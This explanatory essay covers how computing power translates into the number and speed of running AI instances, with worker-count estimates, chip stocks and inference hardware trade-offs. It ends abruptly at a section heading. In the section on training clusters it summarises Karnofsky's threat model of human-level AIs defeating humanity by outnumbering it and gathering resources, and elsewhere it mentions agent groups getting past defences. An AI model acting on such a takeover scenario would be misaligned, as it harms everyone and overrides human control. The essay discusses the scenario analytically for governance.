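# How the number and speed of running AI instances add up to power, and what this means for governance

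## What an AI instance is, and what computing power buys

A large language model, such as ChatGPT or Claude, is an AI system that reads text and writes more of it. Once a company has built such a model, it can use the same chips to run many copies at once or fewer copies at higher speed. Some forecasters conclude that a large enough stock of chips would amount to a superintelligence, a system that far outperforms any human intellectually, even if no single copy were smarter than a person. If they are right, this matters a good deal for AI governance (the laws, norms and institutions that steer how people build and use AI), because chips are much easier to find and count than ideas.

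### Training a model and running it

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) divides the life of a model into development and deployment. During development, engineers design a neural network and train it by feeding it vast amounts of data and adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds to an input. Training takes more computation than any other part of development. During deployment, people use the finished model, and many copies of it can run at once.

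Models process text in tokens, chunks that average about three quarters of an English word. Engineers measure computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication on a chip. They give the total computation for a training run in FLOP and the capacity of a data centre in FLOP/s, the number of these operations it can perform per second.

To process a token, a chip does one multiplication and one addition for each parameter the model uses, or about two FLOP per parameter. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), OpenAI's paper on GPT-3, used this rule to calculate training budgets, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) uses it for models that reason at length. The rule counts only active parameters, since some designs leave part of the network idle on any given token. It also leaves out attention,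 the mechanism that relates each token to the text around it. Attention takes more computation as the text gets longer, so an instance deep in a long document needs more FLOP per token than one that has just started.

Training takes about three times as much computation per token as running, because it also requires calculating how each parameter should change. A model with 100 billion active parameters needs about 200 billion FLOP per token to run and 600 billion to train, so training it on ten trillion tokens takes 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. In the same length of time and at the same efficiency, the chips used for training could run the finished model on thirty trillion tokens, which is the starting point for talk of huge AI populations.

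The developer pays for training only once, and copying the resulting file of parameters costs next to nothing. Sastry and colleagues class trained models, along with data and algorithms, as non-rivalrous goods, meaning that one person's use of them leaves just as much for everybody else. But chips are physical objects, and a chip that is busy with one job is unavailable for another. A firm with spare chips can run a second copy of its best model, while finding a second engineer as good as its best one may take years.

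### What counts as one instance

An instance is one running copy of a model, working on its own stream of text with its own context (the text it can currently draw on). *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025), a proposal for giving AI agents verifiable identities, adds the copy's state, memory and history of interactions to the definition, so a fork of an existing agent becomes a separate instance and diverges from its parent. *IDs for AI Systems* (2024) distinguishes the model, the system (the model plus the software that runs it) and the instance. It warns that instances may not be clearly separate, depending on how a developer builds the system: two instances can merge, and events in one branch can affect the behaviour of another.

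The philosopher David Chalmers faces the same difficulty in asking what a person is talking to when using a language model. Congdon (2025), in *On and Contra Chalmers on LLM Interlocutors*, lists the candidates: the model itself, the hardware that serves it, a "virtual instance" spread over several machines, or the conversation thread. Chalmers, in *What We Talk to When We Talk to Language Models*, favours a virtual entity tied to the thread, while Congdon regards the search for a physical location as a dead end. For counting workers, though, the thread is the natural unit, since each thread carries a task and uses tokens.

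Lawyers also need a way to count AIs. In *How to Count AIs* (2026), a paper on liability, a hypothetical agent spawns seventeen instances of itself to tune a computer network, and the question is whether that makes one agent or seventeen. The answer hardly matters for calculating chip use, because seventeen streams of text take seventeen times as much computing power as one. It matters more for estimating what the seventeen can achieve together. Copies of one model share their training and may share their blind spots, so seventeen of them could be worth far fewer than seventeen independent contributors. An instance may also exist only for the length of a job, as the paper points out, so a "population" of instances is closer to a rate of work than to a headcount.

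### Three uses for the same chips

An operator with a fixed amount of running compute (the FLOP/s available for operating trained models) can use it for more instances, for faster instances, or for more thinking on each task. An identity ties these together:

**instances × tokens per second each × FLOP per token = FLOP/s in use**

Suppose a machine delivers 10¹⁵ FLOP/s of useful work and runs the model with 100 billion active parameters. Dividing 10¹⁵ by 2 × 10¹¹ leaves 5,000 tokens per second for all instances together, which is the machine's throughput. If a routine task takes 1,000 tokens, the operator might divide the throughput in any of these ways:

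| Use | Instances | Tokens per second each | Tokens per task | Time per task | Tasks per hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More instances | 100 | 50 | 1,000 | 20 seconds | 18,000 |
| Faster instances | 10 | 500 | 1,000 | 2 seconds | 18,000 |
| More thinking | 100 | 50 | 20,000 | 400 seconds | 900 |

A hundred instances finish as many tasks in an hour as ten instances running ten times as fast, but the fast ones finish each task sooner. This matters little for sorting unrelated letters and a great deal for a job in which every step depends on the one before. Because of how chips are designed, operators cannot trade number for speed as freely as the table suggests.

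The identity has no separate term for more thinking, which is a decision about how many tokens to use on each task. The survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) measures thinking by the tokens a model generates or the lines of reasoning it explores before it answers. The survey cites work in which a smaller model, given a well-chosen amount of thinking, beat larger ones on hard reasoning problems. It adds that the gains are not guaranteed and depend on the task and on the method of searching for and checking answers.

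Extra thinking also overlaps with the other two uses. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) sorts the methods into parallel scaling, where the model answers the same question many times and a vote or a checker selects one answer; sequential scaling, where the model revises its work in rounds; and internal scaling, where the model itself adjusts how long it reasons. Parallel scaling is the most common, and it in effect runs more instances on one question. Long reasoning in a single stream benefits from serial speed, because a faster instance can do more of it before a deadline.

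The operator can also reduce the FLOP per token by running a smaller model. A model with 10 billion active parameters needs a tenth as many FLOP per token, so the same machine could support 1,000 instances at 50 tokens per second. Each instance would probably be less capable, which raises the question of how far greater numbers can make up for lower individual capability.

### Bostrom's three forms of superintelligence

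The usual terms for that question come from chapter 3 of *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. He distinguishes speed, collective and quality forms of superintelligence, and *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* (2018) reproduces his definitions.

A **speed superintelligence** "can do all that a human intellect can do, but much faster". Bostrom's example is a brain emulation, a software copy of a human brain running on fast hardware. *On the potential of superfast minds* (Milan 2024) quotes his claim that an emulation at ten thousand times human speed could write a PhD thesis in an afternoon, and one at a million times could do a millennium of intellectual work in a working day (eight hours times a million is a little over nine hundred years). But the rest of the world does not speed up. At ten thousand times human speed, a dropped teacup would seem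 to take several hours to reach the floor. Bostrom's partial remedy, according to *Superintelligence 5*, Katja Grace's notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, is for such a mind to be very small or to live in a virtual environment. That would not help much with drug development because, as one member of the group observed, somebody still has to wait years to see what a drug does to patients.

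A **collective superintelligence** is a group of many lesser intellects that together vastly outperform any existing mind or group across many very general domains. This is a demanding standard, because existing groups include companies, universities and states. According to Bostrom, a collective does best on problems that its members can divide up and work on in parallel, and it improves when it gains members or organises them better. He had argued similarly in an earlier essay that humanity can get better at solving problems together by adding people or giving them better tools for communication.

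Bostrom takes the idea to an extreme with MegaEarth, an imaginary planet with a million times our population. If one person in ten billion is a Newton or an Einstein, MegaEarth has 700,000 of them alive at once, and Bostrom expects new ideas to arrive very quickly. A member of the reading group objected that adding scientists has not sped up discovery in the past. By his own count, significant advances per scientist fell by a factor of 1,000 to 10,000 between 1800 and 2000, roughly cancelling the growth in the number of scientists. Others replied that earlier generations had made the easy discoveries, and one doubted that science could shrink to its size in the 1700s without harming progress. Because the count was unpublished and the argument informal, they don't settle whether a million times as many workers would make a million times as many discoveries or far fewer.

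A **quality superintelligence** is "at least as fast as a human mind and vastly qualitatively smarter". It can do intellectual work that people in practice cannot do at all. Bostrom explains it by comparison with other animals, and with people who lack a particular cognitive ability that most people have. Chimpanzees could not do physics even if they had more time or there were more of them.

Grace's notes compare the advantages of speed and number. Adding members helps only where a task can be divided, creates communication overhead, and cannot make any single member faster. A person running at ten times normal speed finds a fact on the internet in a tenth of the time, while ten people searching in parallel find it only a little sooner than one. Grace infers that a speed intelligence can do at least as well as a comparable collective at anything the collective can do. She considers one counterexample,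 the variety of knowledge that different people bring to a group, but replies that a single fast system could take different approaches at different times.

### Why quality might not follow from number and speed

AISafety.info, a site of introductory articles on AI risk, uses corporations to illustrate what adding more workers can and cannot achieve. A company can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once because both jobs can be divided into tasks that one person can do. But no number of employees could write an operating system in a minute, and ten thousand average physicists trying to invent general relativity would probably have failed where Einstein succeeded. Nobody has tested the claim about physicists, but the reasoning is that some problems require an insight that no member of the group can have, and dividing up the work doesn't help with those.

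*GATE* (2025), an economic model of AI automation, builds a limit of this sort into its equations. In GATE, compute used to run AI both powers more AI systems and "stretches" a smaller AI model to handle tasks that would otherwise need a larger one. But if a task is too complex for the AI model as trained, extra compute for running it isn't enough, and the developer has to train a larger one. This limit is an assumption, so it isn't evidence about real systems, but it is a precise statement of what a sceptic about number and speed believes.

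A serious reply is that a person with enough paper and patience can carry out any computation step by step, so nothing a cleverer mind computes is strictly beyond a human one, and a fast enough human-level mind could work through it in reasonable time. But it would have to know which computation to carry out. Bostrom answers by separating direct reach from indirect reach. The three forms differ in direct reach because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually bring about the others. For example, a large enough collective of ordinary researchers might build a smarter mind. On that view, quality comes late, and how late depends on how quickly large numbers of ordinary minds make progress on building better ones.

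### The argument from chips to power

Put together, the case for treating computing power as a measure of AI power runs as follows.

1. Running compute gives instances and speed.
2. Instances and speed give joint ability, perhaps enough for a collective or speed superintelligence.
3. Joint ability gives power, the capacity to get things done in the world, including against opposition.
4. So whoever governs computing power governs the power of AI.

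Step 1 is mostly engineering. The identity above is arithmetic, and the remaining work is to find out how many chips exist, how much of their rated capacity they deliver and how fast a single instance can run. Step 2 is much harder. The evidence on it comes from formal models of research and production, controlled experiments that compare teams of AI agents with single agents, and records of large groups of agents in use. Those records also bear on step 3, since they show whether many instances working together can get past defences or obtain resources. Power also depends on more than ability, because a highly capable team without money, equipment or permission to act may accomplish little.

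Step 4 rests partly on the properties of chips. Sastry and colleagues argue that computing power suits policymakers because it is detectable (large-scale AI work takes thousands of specialised chips and a lot of electricity), excludable (an owner can keep others off the hardware) and quantifiable, and because a small number of firms dominate the supply chain. But step 4 also needs the premise that people cannot get much power without chips, whereas steps 1 to 3 establish only that a large stock of chips is enough for power. Sastry and colleagues caution that compute alone does not determine what AI can do, and that some specialised systems with modest needs could pose major risks. *Building Safer AGI by introducing Artificial Stupidity* adds the case of a machine that is qualitatively superintelligent even though restricted hardware holds it to human speed, which a regulator who counted only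 chips would miss.

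## Estimates of how many instances existing chips could run

AI companies do not report how many workers their chips could replace, so forecasters have to calculate it. They divide the computing power available for running a model by the computing power that one worker needs:

**workers = available FLOP/s ÷ (FLOP per token × tokens per second for one worker)**

This is the identity for running compute, solved for the number of instances, with a human pace of work in place of each instance's real speed. The result is a number of human-equivalent workers, where one worker means the AI output that matches one person's working day on tasks the AI can do. An instance may count as ten such workers if it is fast, or as a tenth of one if it is slow.

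Published estimates range from about a hundred thousand to hundreds of millions of instances, and the range for 2030 is much wider. Forecasters disagree about which chips to count, how much of their rated speed the chips deliver, how large the model is and, most of all, how many tokens equal a day of human work.

### Running copies on the training cluster

Early forecasters knew little about the chips companies used to serve customers, so they started from the chips a company must have had to train its model. Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, did this for GPT-4, OpenAI's main model of 2023. He assumed a training run of 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP over 115 days, which takes 3 × 10¹⁸ FLOP/s. He also assumed the model had 500 billion parameters and so needed 10¹² FLOP per token, which meant the same chips could generate three million tokens per second. At ten tokens per second,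 the rate he assumed for a person, they could run 300,000 copies.

The size of the model matters less here than one might expect. Because training takes three times as many FLOP per token as running, whatever the model's size, the number of parameters cancels out:

**workers = 3 × training tokens ÷ (training time × tokens per second for one worker)**

Davidson's inputs imply about ten trillion training tokens. Three times that many, spread over 115 days, gives his figure of three million tokens per second. If a company trained a model ten times larger on the same text in the same time, it would need ten times the chips, but each copy would also need ten times the computing power to run, so the number of copies would stay the same. Training on more data in that time would increase the number. Davidson assumed that each new generation would have ten times the parameters and ten times the data,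 so he expected three million copies of GPT-5 and thirty million of GPT-6. The formula assumes that chips are as efficient at running a model as at training one, but they are usually less efficient at running it.

Holden Karnofsky, who then helped to run Open Philanthropy, applied the same reasoning in 2022 to a hypothetical system. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, a post on his blog Cold Takes, he argued that whoever built the first human-level AI could run several hundred million copies of it for about a year each, with only the computing power used to create it. That would be over a thousand times the staff of Google and 5 to 10 per cent of the world's working-age population. He wanted to show that AIs no cleverer than people could defeat humanity by outnumbering it and gathering more resources.

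Karnofsky took his inputs, with adjustments, from Ajeya Cotra's "biological anchors" report, which estimates the computing needs of advanced AI by comparison with living things. He assumed that the system would arrive around 2036, take 10³⁰ FLOP to train and need 10¹⁴ FLOP/s to run. The computation used for training could therefore run the system for a total of 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years. His figure for running the system is a tenth of the report's central estimate. Using the central estimate with the same training run would give 30 million years, although Karnofsky notes that using all the report's central assumptions would give a larger number than his own.

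He calculated an amount of work, and the number of copies that can run at once depends on how fast the operator's chips can do it. Chips that took a year to train the system could run about 300 million copies at once. If training took only 100 days, the chips could run more than a billion, which would do in 100 days the work that 300 million copies do in a year.

### "Millions of instances" at 10 to 100 times human speed

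Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, gave figures in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) and repeated them word for word in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026). Under his definition of "powerful AI", a company could reuse the resources that trained the model to run "millions of instances of it", each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He bases the number of instances on how large he expected computing clusters to be by about 2027. He adds that slow software or the physical world could limit the instances.

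Amodei does not show how he got from cluster sizes to millions of instances, but we can use the formula to roughly estimate what his claim requires. A million instances at ten times Davidson's human pace would generate 100 million tokens per second. The training cluster could manage that after a 100-day run only if the model had trained on nearly 300 trillion tokens, about thirty times what Davidson assumed for GPT-4. At a hundred times human pace, it would need to have trained on ten times as many. A company could also reach these rates by adding chips after training, but then we could no longer estimate the number of copies from the training run.

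He explained the speeds by noting that models in 2024 could read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, and that over the years larger models had reduced speeds about as much as better chips had increased them. How much faster than a human this is depends heavily on the human activity used for comparison. If a page is 500 words, a model that writes it in twenty seconds produces 1,500 words per minute. That is almost thirty times the 52 words per minute of an average typist, but only about four times the 380 words per minute at which people are sometimes estimated to think.

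In the 2026 essay, Amodei asks the reader to imagine a country of 50 million people, all more capable than any Nobel Prize winner. He says that AI systems can operate hundreds of times faster than humans, but gives the country only ten cognitive actions for each of ours. He offers these figures as a way for a national security adviser to picture the problem, and I would not read them as estimates.

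### Five methods and a forecast for 2027

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, gave a higher estimate in *Situational Awareness* (2024) of perhaps 100 million human-equivalents once human-level AI arrives. He assumed that a person's inner monologue runs at 100 tokens per minute, a sixth of Davidson's rate. He also expected the cost per token to stay roughly flat as models improved, because better algorithms would offset the models' larger size.

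Later that year, participants in an AI safety course compared several of these methods, and their results depended heavily on the assumed cost per token. Their estimates for 2030 equate one person with 13 tokens per second. If running cost rises in proportion to training compute, a developer can run about 7,800 human-level AIs. If cost per token stays at GPT-4's level, it can run 6.1 billion. A method based on the expected number of chips and their measured output gives about 20 million. The participants favored the first assumption least, since it is hard to see why the ratio of running cost to training compute would stay constant. They also allowed for models that need more tokens than a person to do the same work, which reduces the population proportionally.

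Romeo Dean's *Compute Forecast* (2025), a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario about how superintelligence might arrive, starts from the hardware instead. To generate a token, a chip has to load the model's parameters and a stored record of the text so far from memory. Memory therefore limits both how many copies fit on a chip and how fast they run. Dean imagines a purpose-built 2027 chip with 17.8 terabytes of memory, running a ten-trillion-parameter model. The model takes up 5 terabytes, and after setting some memory aside, Dean has 11 terabytes left for the copies' records. He says this is enough for 440 copies, each with 20,000 tokens of text.

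But his stated dimensions (250 layers with a width of 50,000) come to about 250 gigabytes per copy, even at four bits for each stored number, so only 44 copies would fit. Fitting 440 would require a model design that compresses its records about tenfold, which some existing designs can do.

Dean expects the leading company to devote 6 per cent of its computing power to running AI researchers. His detailed table lists 300,000 copies at 230 tokens per second in early 2027, rising to 600,000 at 430 tokens per second by the end of the year. His summary instead gives about a million copies at the end of the year, each running at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. The summary therefore implies a total of some 670 million tokens per second, while the table implies about 260 million.

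### Epoch AI's estimate for OpenAI

By October 2025, enough had been reported about OpenAI's hardware to base an estimate on the chips that served its customers. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, estimated the company's total stock at about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, meaning the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same combined rated speed. About 480,000 of these, or 44 per cent, went to running models. Epoch assumed the chips delivered 5 to 30 per cent of their rated speed, giving about 10²⁵ FLOP per day.

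OpenAI's main model at the time was GPT-5, which Epoch thinks had between 50 billion and 300 billion active parameters. Each token would then take 100 billion to 600 billion FLOP, and the chips could generate between 10 trillion and 100 trillion tokens per day. Epoch compared this with an estimate based on usage. ChatGPT probably sent about four billion messages a day. If the average message was 4,000 tokens, and software that calls OpenAI's models directly added a quarter more, the total would be 20 trillion tokens per day.

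Combining the two approaches gave a median of 19 trillion tokens per day. Google's models reportedly processed 980 trillion tokens in July 2025, or more than 30 trillion per day, so the estimate is at least plausible. The comparison is loose because tokens processed can include text that a model only reads.

Epoch then converted tokens into workers in two ways. The first assumes that a person thinks at 380 words per minute for eight hours a day, or about 240,000 tokens, so 19 trillion tokens corresponds to about 80 million workers. The second uses tests by METR, an organisation that measures how long a task (in human working time) AI systems can complete. GPT-5 typically used 100,000 to 1 million tokens on a software task that takes a person an hour, or 0.8 to 8 million tokens for an eight-hour day. At that rate, 19 trillion tokens corresponds to only 2.4 to 24 million workers.

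A token of GPT-5's output can be worth more or less than a token of human thought, depending on the task. An hour of human thinking at 380 words per minute is about 30,000 tokens, while in METR's figures GPT-5 used between three and thirty times as many on an hour's work. Epoch notes that GPT-5 needs far fewer tokens for translation than human thinking time would suggest. Epoch therefore gave weight to both conversions and arrived at a median of 7 million workers, with a 90 per cent interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. The median works out at about 2.7 million tokens per worker per day.

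Applying the different definitions of a worker to the same chips gives the following:

| What counts as one worker | Needs per day | Workers on OpenAI's chips |
|---|---|---|
| Aschenbrenner: 100 tokens per minute, day and night | 144,000 tokens | 130 million |
| Epoch AI: human thinking speed for eight hours | 240,000 tokens | 80 million |
| Davidson: 10 tokens per second, day and night | 864,000 tokens | 22 million |
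| Epoch AI: GPT-5's use on METR's tasks, over eight hours | 0.8 to 8 million tokens | 2.4 to 24 million |
| Karnofsky: 10¹⁴ FLOP/s, day and night | 8.6 × 10¹⁸ FLOP | 1.2 million |
| Human brain at 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, day and night | 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP | 116,000 |

The top row is more than a thousand times the bottom one, although nothing about the hardware has changed.

The brain figure comes from a 2020 report by Joe Carlsmith for Open Philanthropy. He thought it more likely than not that 10¹⁵ FLOP/s is enough to match the brain's performance, given the right software. Epoch AI rounds the resulting count of 116,000 to 100,000 and calls it around 500 times smaller than its own estimate of 7 million, but the correct ratio is about 60. Even 60 overstates the difference, because it compares brains that run day and night with people who work eight hours a day. Counted in eight-hour shifts, the chips would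 support almost 350,000 brains, about 20 times fewer than Epoch AI's estimate.

Part of the remaining difference is probably because the two methods measure different things. At about 5 × 10¹¹ FLOP per token, generating text at the speed of human thought takes a little over 4 × 10¹² FLOP/s, less than 1/200 of Carlsmith's figure for the brain. Either GPT-5 does the same work with far less computation, or the words in a person's head are a small part of what the brain does. The second seems likely to me for most jobs, in which case a worker count based on words would be too high.

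### How the earlier figures have held up

Karnofsky's claim of several hundred million copies depends on hardware that no company yet had in October 2025. The chips OpenAI had for running models at that time would have needed about 270 years to perform 10³⁰ FLOP. Under Karnofsky's assumption about how much compute each copy needs, they could have supported about 1.2 million copies.

Davidson's forecast of three million copies of GPT-5 was too low by his own measure, which equates one person with ten tokens per second. At that rate, Epoch's figure of 19 trillion tokens per day amounts to 22 million people. The forecast was low partly because Davidson counted only the training cluster, while Epoch counted the chips that served customers. He also expected GPT-5 to have about five trillion parameters, ten times as many as GPT-4, whereas Epoch estimates that it has at most 300 billion active parameters.

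The comparison from the AI safety course was fairly accurate on tokens per second. Its flat-cost method implied about 100 million for 2025, and Epoch's estimate for OpenAI is 220 million. It was less accurate on hardware. The participants worked backwards from the expected size of training runs and got about a quarter of the compute for running models that Epoch later estimated for OpenAI alone.

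Dean's figures for copies are forecasts for 2027, so it's too early to test them, but they look less extraordinary next to Epoch's figures. Six hundred thousand copies at 430 tokens per second would produce about 22 trillion tokens per day, roughly what OpenAI was already producing in 2025. Dean's scenario stands out because each copy is supposed to be superintelligent by the end of 2027, and he warns that this part of the forecast depends on the rapid progress described in AI 2027.

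### The laboratories' chips since then

The newest estimates for individual laboratories are in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), which gives the chips each one was using at the end of 2025, for research and training as well as for running models:

| Laboratory | H100-equivalents, December 2025 | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
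| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

OpenAI's figure is the best supported, because the company has disclosed its electrical capacity, which was 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025. *AI Chip Users Documentation* (Epoch AI, 2026) assumes that each year's new capacity went to the mix of chips Nvidia was selling at the time, and calculates how many of each type that capacity could power. This gives 103,000 H100-equivalents in 2023, 386,000 in 2024 and 1.74 million in 2025, about a 17-fold rise in two years. A separate calculation from OpenAI's spending on cloud computing gives a similar figure of 1.64 million for the end of 2025.

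The other laboratories' figures rest on weaker evidence. Anthropic's comes mainly from a memo in which OpenAI, a competitor, told its investors that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts. For Google DeepMind and Meta, Epoch AI had to estimate how the parent company divided its hardware between the laboratory and other work such as advertising. It puts DeepMind's share of Google's working AI chips at 46 per cent, but considers anything from a third to two-thirds plausible.

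OpenAI divided its computing power about equally between research and running models in 2025. Half of its 1.74 million H100-equivalents is 870,000, or 1.8 times the 480,000 in Epoch's earlier calculation. With the same model, efficiency and conversion rates, the median estimate would rise from 7 million workers to about 13 million. If all five laboratories had used half their chips this way, they could have run about 45 million workers between them. This total is rough because Anthropic used most of its compute for research and training, and all the uncertainty in Epoch's original estimate still applies.

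These stocks also let us check the hardware half of the AI 2027 forecast. Dean expected the world to have 18 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2025. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports over 15 million in January. He also expected the leading company to average a million during 2025, and OpenAI went from 386,000 to 1.74 million over the year, an average of about a million. His forecast for the leading company in 2026 is four million.

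There are no comparable estimates of the chip stock for 2026 yet, but spending has kept growing quickly. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (Josh You, 2026) reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, against $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI has committed about $50 billion for 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget. But a dollar does not always buy the same amount of computing. According to *Anthropic reports $567 million loss* (Hindustan Times, 2026), demand exceeded the capacity Anthropic had booked, so the company bought another $5 billion of short-term capacity at well above its usual price.

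Announced gigawatts need similar care, because a contracted data centre can't run any instances until it is built. OpenAI has said that it reached its goal of 10 gigawatts in the United States years early, but The Decoder's *OpenAI says it hit its 10 gigawatt compute goal* notes that the company had contracted three of those gigawatts in the previous 90 days. Mint's *Why was Claude Mythos really delayed?* reports that in April 2026 OpenAI projected operating capacity in the low double digits of gigawatts in 2027 and about 30 gigawatts by 2030. Dean forecast around 10 gigawatts for the leading company at the end of 2027.

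*Global AI computing capacity is doubling every 7 months* (Luke Emberson) estimates that the world's AI computing capacity has grown about 3.3-fold a year since 2022. If models and conversion rates stayed the same, the number of AI workers these chips could run would also double every seven months. But most of the chips are already in use, and Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) estimates that demand for tokens is growing about tenfold a year, much faster than supply. A company that wanted to put ten million AI workers on its own project would have to turn away customers or take chips from its researchers.

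### Which tasks, and whether the work adds up

Epoch states that 7 million digital workers could not do the jobs of 7 million people. Current AI systems cannot do many tasks that people can, however much running compute they use, and for those tasks the number of human-equivalent workers is zero. The count is more meaningful for tasks like debugging, where GPT-5 could do an hour's work for $1 to $10, while a software engineer might cost $50 to $100. As AI systems learn to do more, the same count will apply to a larger part of the economy.

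Even for software, the METR conversion estimates a day's work by multiplying the tokens for a one-hour task by eight, which treats the day as eight separate one-hour tasks. A single task that takes a person all day may not be equivalent, because the model has to keep track of its earlier decisions and detect its own mistakes, and it may fail however many tokens it has.

It is also unclear what the workers would achieve together. Epoch AI estimates that the leading AI companies have on the order of 10,000 employees, many of whom aren't researchers, so 7 million AI workers would outnumber them by about 700 to one. Epoch suggests that AIs working in parallel could benefit from sharing what each learns from its own experience. But AI research also needs chips for experiments. Dean expects the leading company of late 2027 to use 35 per cent of its computing power for experiments and only 6 per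 cent for running AI researchers. He keeps the second figure low because the company would already have plenty of researchers but too few chips to test their ideas.

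## Hardware measurements of speed, and the trade between speed and number

Each instance has a top speed, which depends mostly on how quickly the chips can fetch data from memory, so an operator can't merge a hundred slow instances into one that runs a hundred times as fast. A lone instance running at top speed leaves most of the chips' arithmetic units idle. The operator can use those units by adding instances, which at first slows each one only slightly. Once the units are fully busy, every further instance slows down the rest.

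### Reading in parallel, writing one token at a time

A model handles a request in two stages. In the first, called prefill, it processes all the tokens of the prompt in parallel and stores intermediate results for each in a key-value cache, so it doesn't have to process the whole text again for every token it writes. In the second, called decoding, it writes its answer one token at a time, because each token depends on those before it.

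During prefill, the chips load the model's parameters from memory and apply them to thousands of tokens at once, which keeps the arithmetic units busy. During decoding, they have to load the parameters again for each new token. Epoch AI's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) gives the example of Kimi K2.6, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, running on a GB200 NVL72, a rack of 72 Nvidia Blackwell chips. Kimi K2.6 has a trillion parameters, of which 32 billion are active for any one token. At four bits each, the trillion parameters take up 500 gigabytes. The rack's memory can deliver 576 terabytes per second, so loading them all takes 0.87 milliseconds. The arithmetic for one user's next token takes less than a thousandth of that time.

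Operators therefore serve users in batches. The chips can load the parameters once and use them to compute the next token for every user in the batch. Each extra user adds little to the loading time, because the chips only have to load that user's cache, which is less than 300 megabytes for a prompt of 8,000 tokens.

### One rack with one user, and with thousands

Epoch AI considers requests in which the model reads 8,000 tokens and writes 1,000. Each user has one instance. For each user, the rack needs about 1 millisecond of arithmetic to read the prompt and 0.5 milliseconds to write the answer. Memory needs 869 milliseconds to deliver the parameters for all 1,000 steps, plus 0.5 milliseconds per user for the caches. While the arithmetic units wait for memory, operators can use them to read the next prompts, a technique known as chunked prefill. The slower of the two processes then sets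 the pace. With B users at once:

**milliseconds to write 1,000 tokens for every user = the larger of 1.5 × B and 869 + 0.5 × B**

The two expressions are equal at 869 users. The figures below are calculated from this formula and do not yet account for the inefficiency of real machines.

| Users at once | Time to write 1,000 tokens each | Tokens per second each | Tokens per second for the rack |
|---|---|---|---|
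| 1 | 0.87 seconds | 1,150 | 1,150 |
| 100 | 0.92 seconds | 1,090 | 109,000 |
| 869 | 1.3 seconds | 767 | 667,000 |
| 8,690 | 13 seconds | 77 | 667,000 |

Going from one user to 869 multiplies the rack's total output by 580 and cuts each user's speed by a third. Beyond 869, total output stays constant, so ten times as many users each get a tenth of the speed. An operator with 8,690 instances could therefore switch to 869 that run ten times as fast without losing any output. But if the operator then went from 869 instances to one, the remaining instance would run only 50 per cent faster and the rack would lose more than 99 per cent of its output.

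The formula slightly underestimates the speed for a single user. Kimi K2.6 consists partly of separate "experts", and each token passes through only a few of them. With fewer than about 100 users, some experts go unused, so the chips don't need to load them. In practice, other delays matter much more when there are so few users.

### What real runs do to the top speed

Epoch AI adjusted its model to fit 111 runs of Kimi K2.5, which appears to have the same core architecture. The runs came from InferenceX, a benchmark by the research firm SemiAnalysis. The best fit had the chips reaching 65 per cent of their rated arithmetic speed and 30 per cent of their rated memory speed. It also had a fixed delay of 5 milliseconds per step, which covers such things as communication between chips and scheduling. These corrections lower Epoch AI's estimate for a full rack from 640,000 tokens per second to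 400,000. (The starting figure is slightly below the table's 667,000 because it comes from a more detailed calculation.)

The rack's total output falls by less than 40 per cent, but the top speed of a single instance falls by almost 90 per cent. At 30 per cent of the rated memory speed, loading the parameters takes 2.9 milliseconds. The fixed delay brings the time per token to 7.9 milliseconds, so the instance generates about 127 tokens per second, compared with 1,150 under the original formula. Total output falls less because a large batch produces tokens for thousands of users during each delay, while a lone instance produces only one token.

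Speculative decoding can recover some of the speed. A small draft model predicts the next several tokens, and the large model checks them all in a single step and keeps those that match its own output. Epoch AI estimates that this makes decoding about three times as fast for a given batch, which would bring the lone instance to around 380 tokens per second.

The estimate of 400,000 tokens per second for a rack is much less certain than the formula makes it look. Before the adjustment, Epoch AI's model overestimated the benchmark speeds by a factor of five on average, though by less in high-throughput runs. The largest of those runs also used far fewer chips than a full rack.

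SemiAnalysis has published measurements for the same kind of rack, also with 8,000 tokens in and 1,000 out:

| Users at once | Tokens per second each | Tokens per second per chip | Cost per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| about 1,203 | 64 | 8,980 | $0.06 |
| about 167 | 103 | 1,545 | $0.33 |
| about 27 | 141 | 733 | $0.70 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, speed rises 2.2-fold and each chip's output falls to a twelfth. With a fixed stock of chips, an operator who chose the faster setting would have about 27 times fewer instances. This is far worse than a one-for-one trade, in which the number of instances would fall only 2.2-fold, and it begins at much lower speeds than the uncorrected formula implies.

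The throughput and cost figures appear to count the tokens the model reads as well as those it writes. If so, a full rack at the slowest setting would write about 72,000 tokens per second, less than a fifth of Epoch AI's estimate of 400,000. That estimate assumes a speed of only 35 tokens per second for each user, so larger batches might close part of the gap, but the racks' true capacity could still be several times lower than Epoch AI estimates.

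### The fastest speeds on offer in 2026

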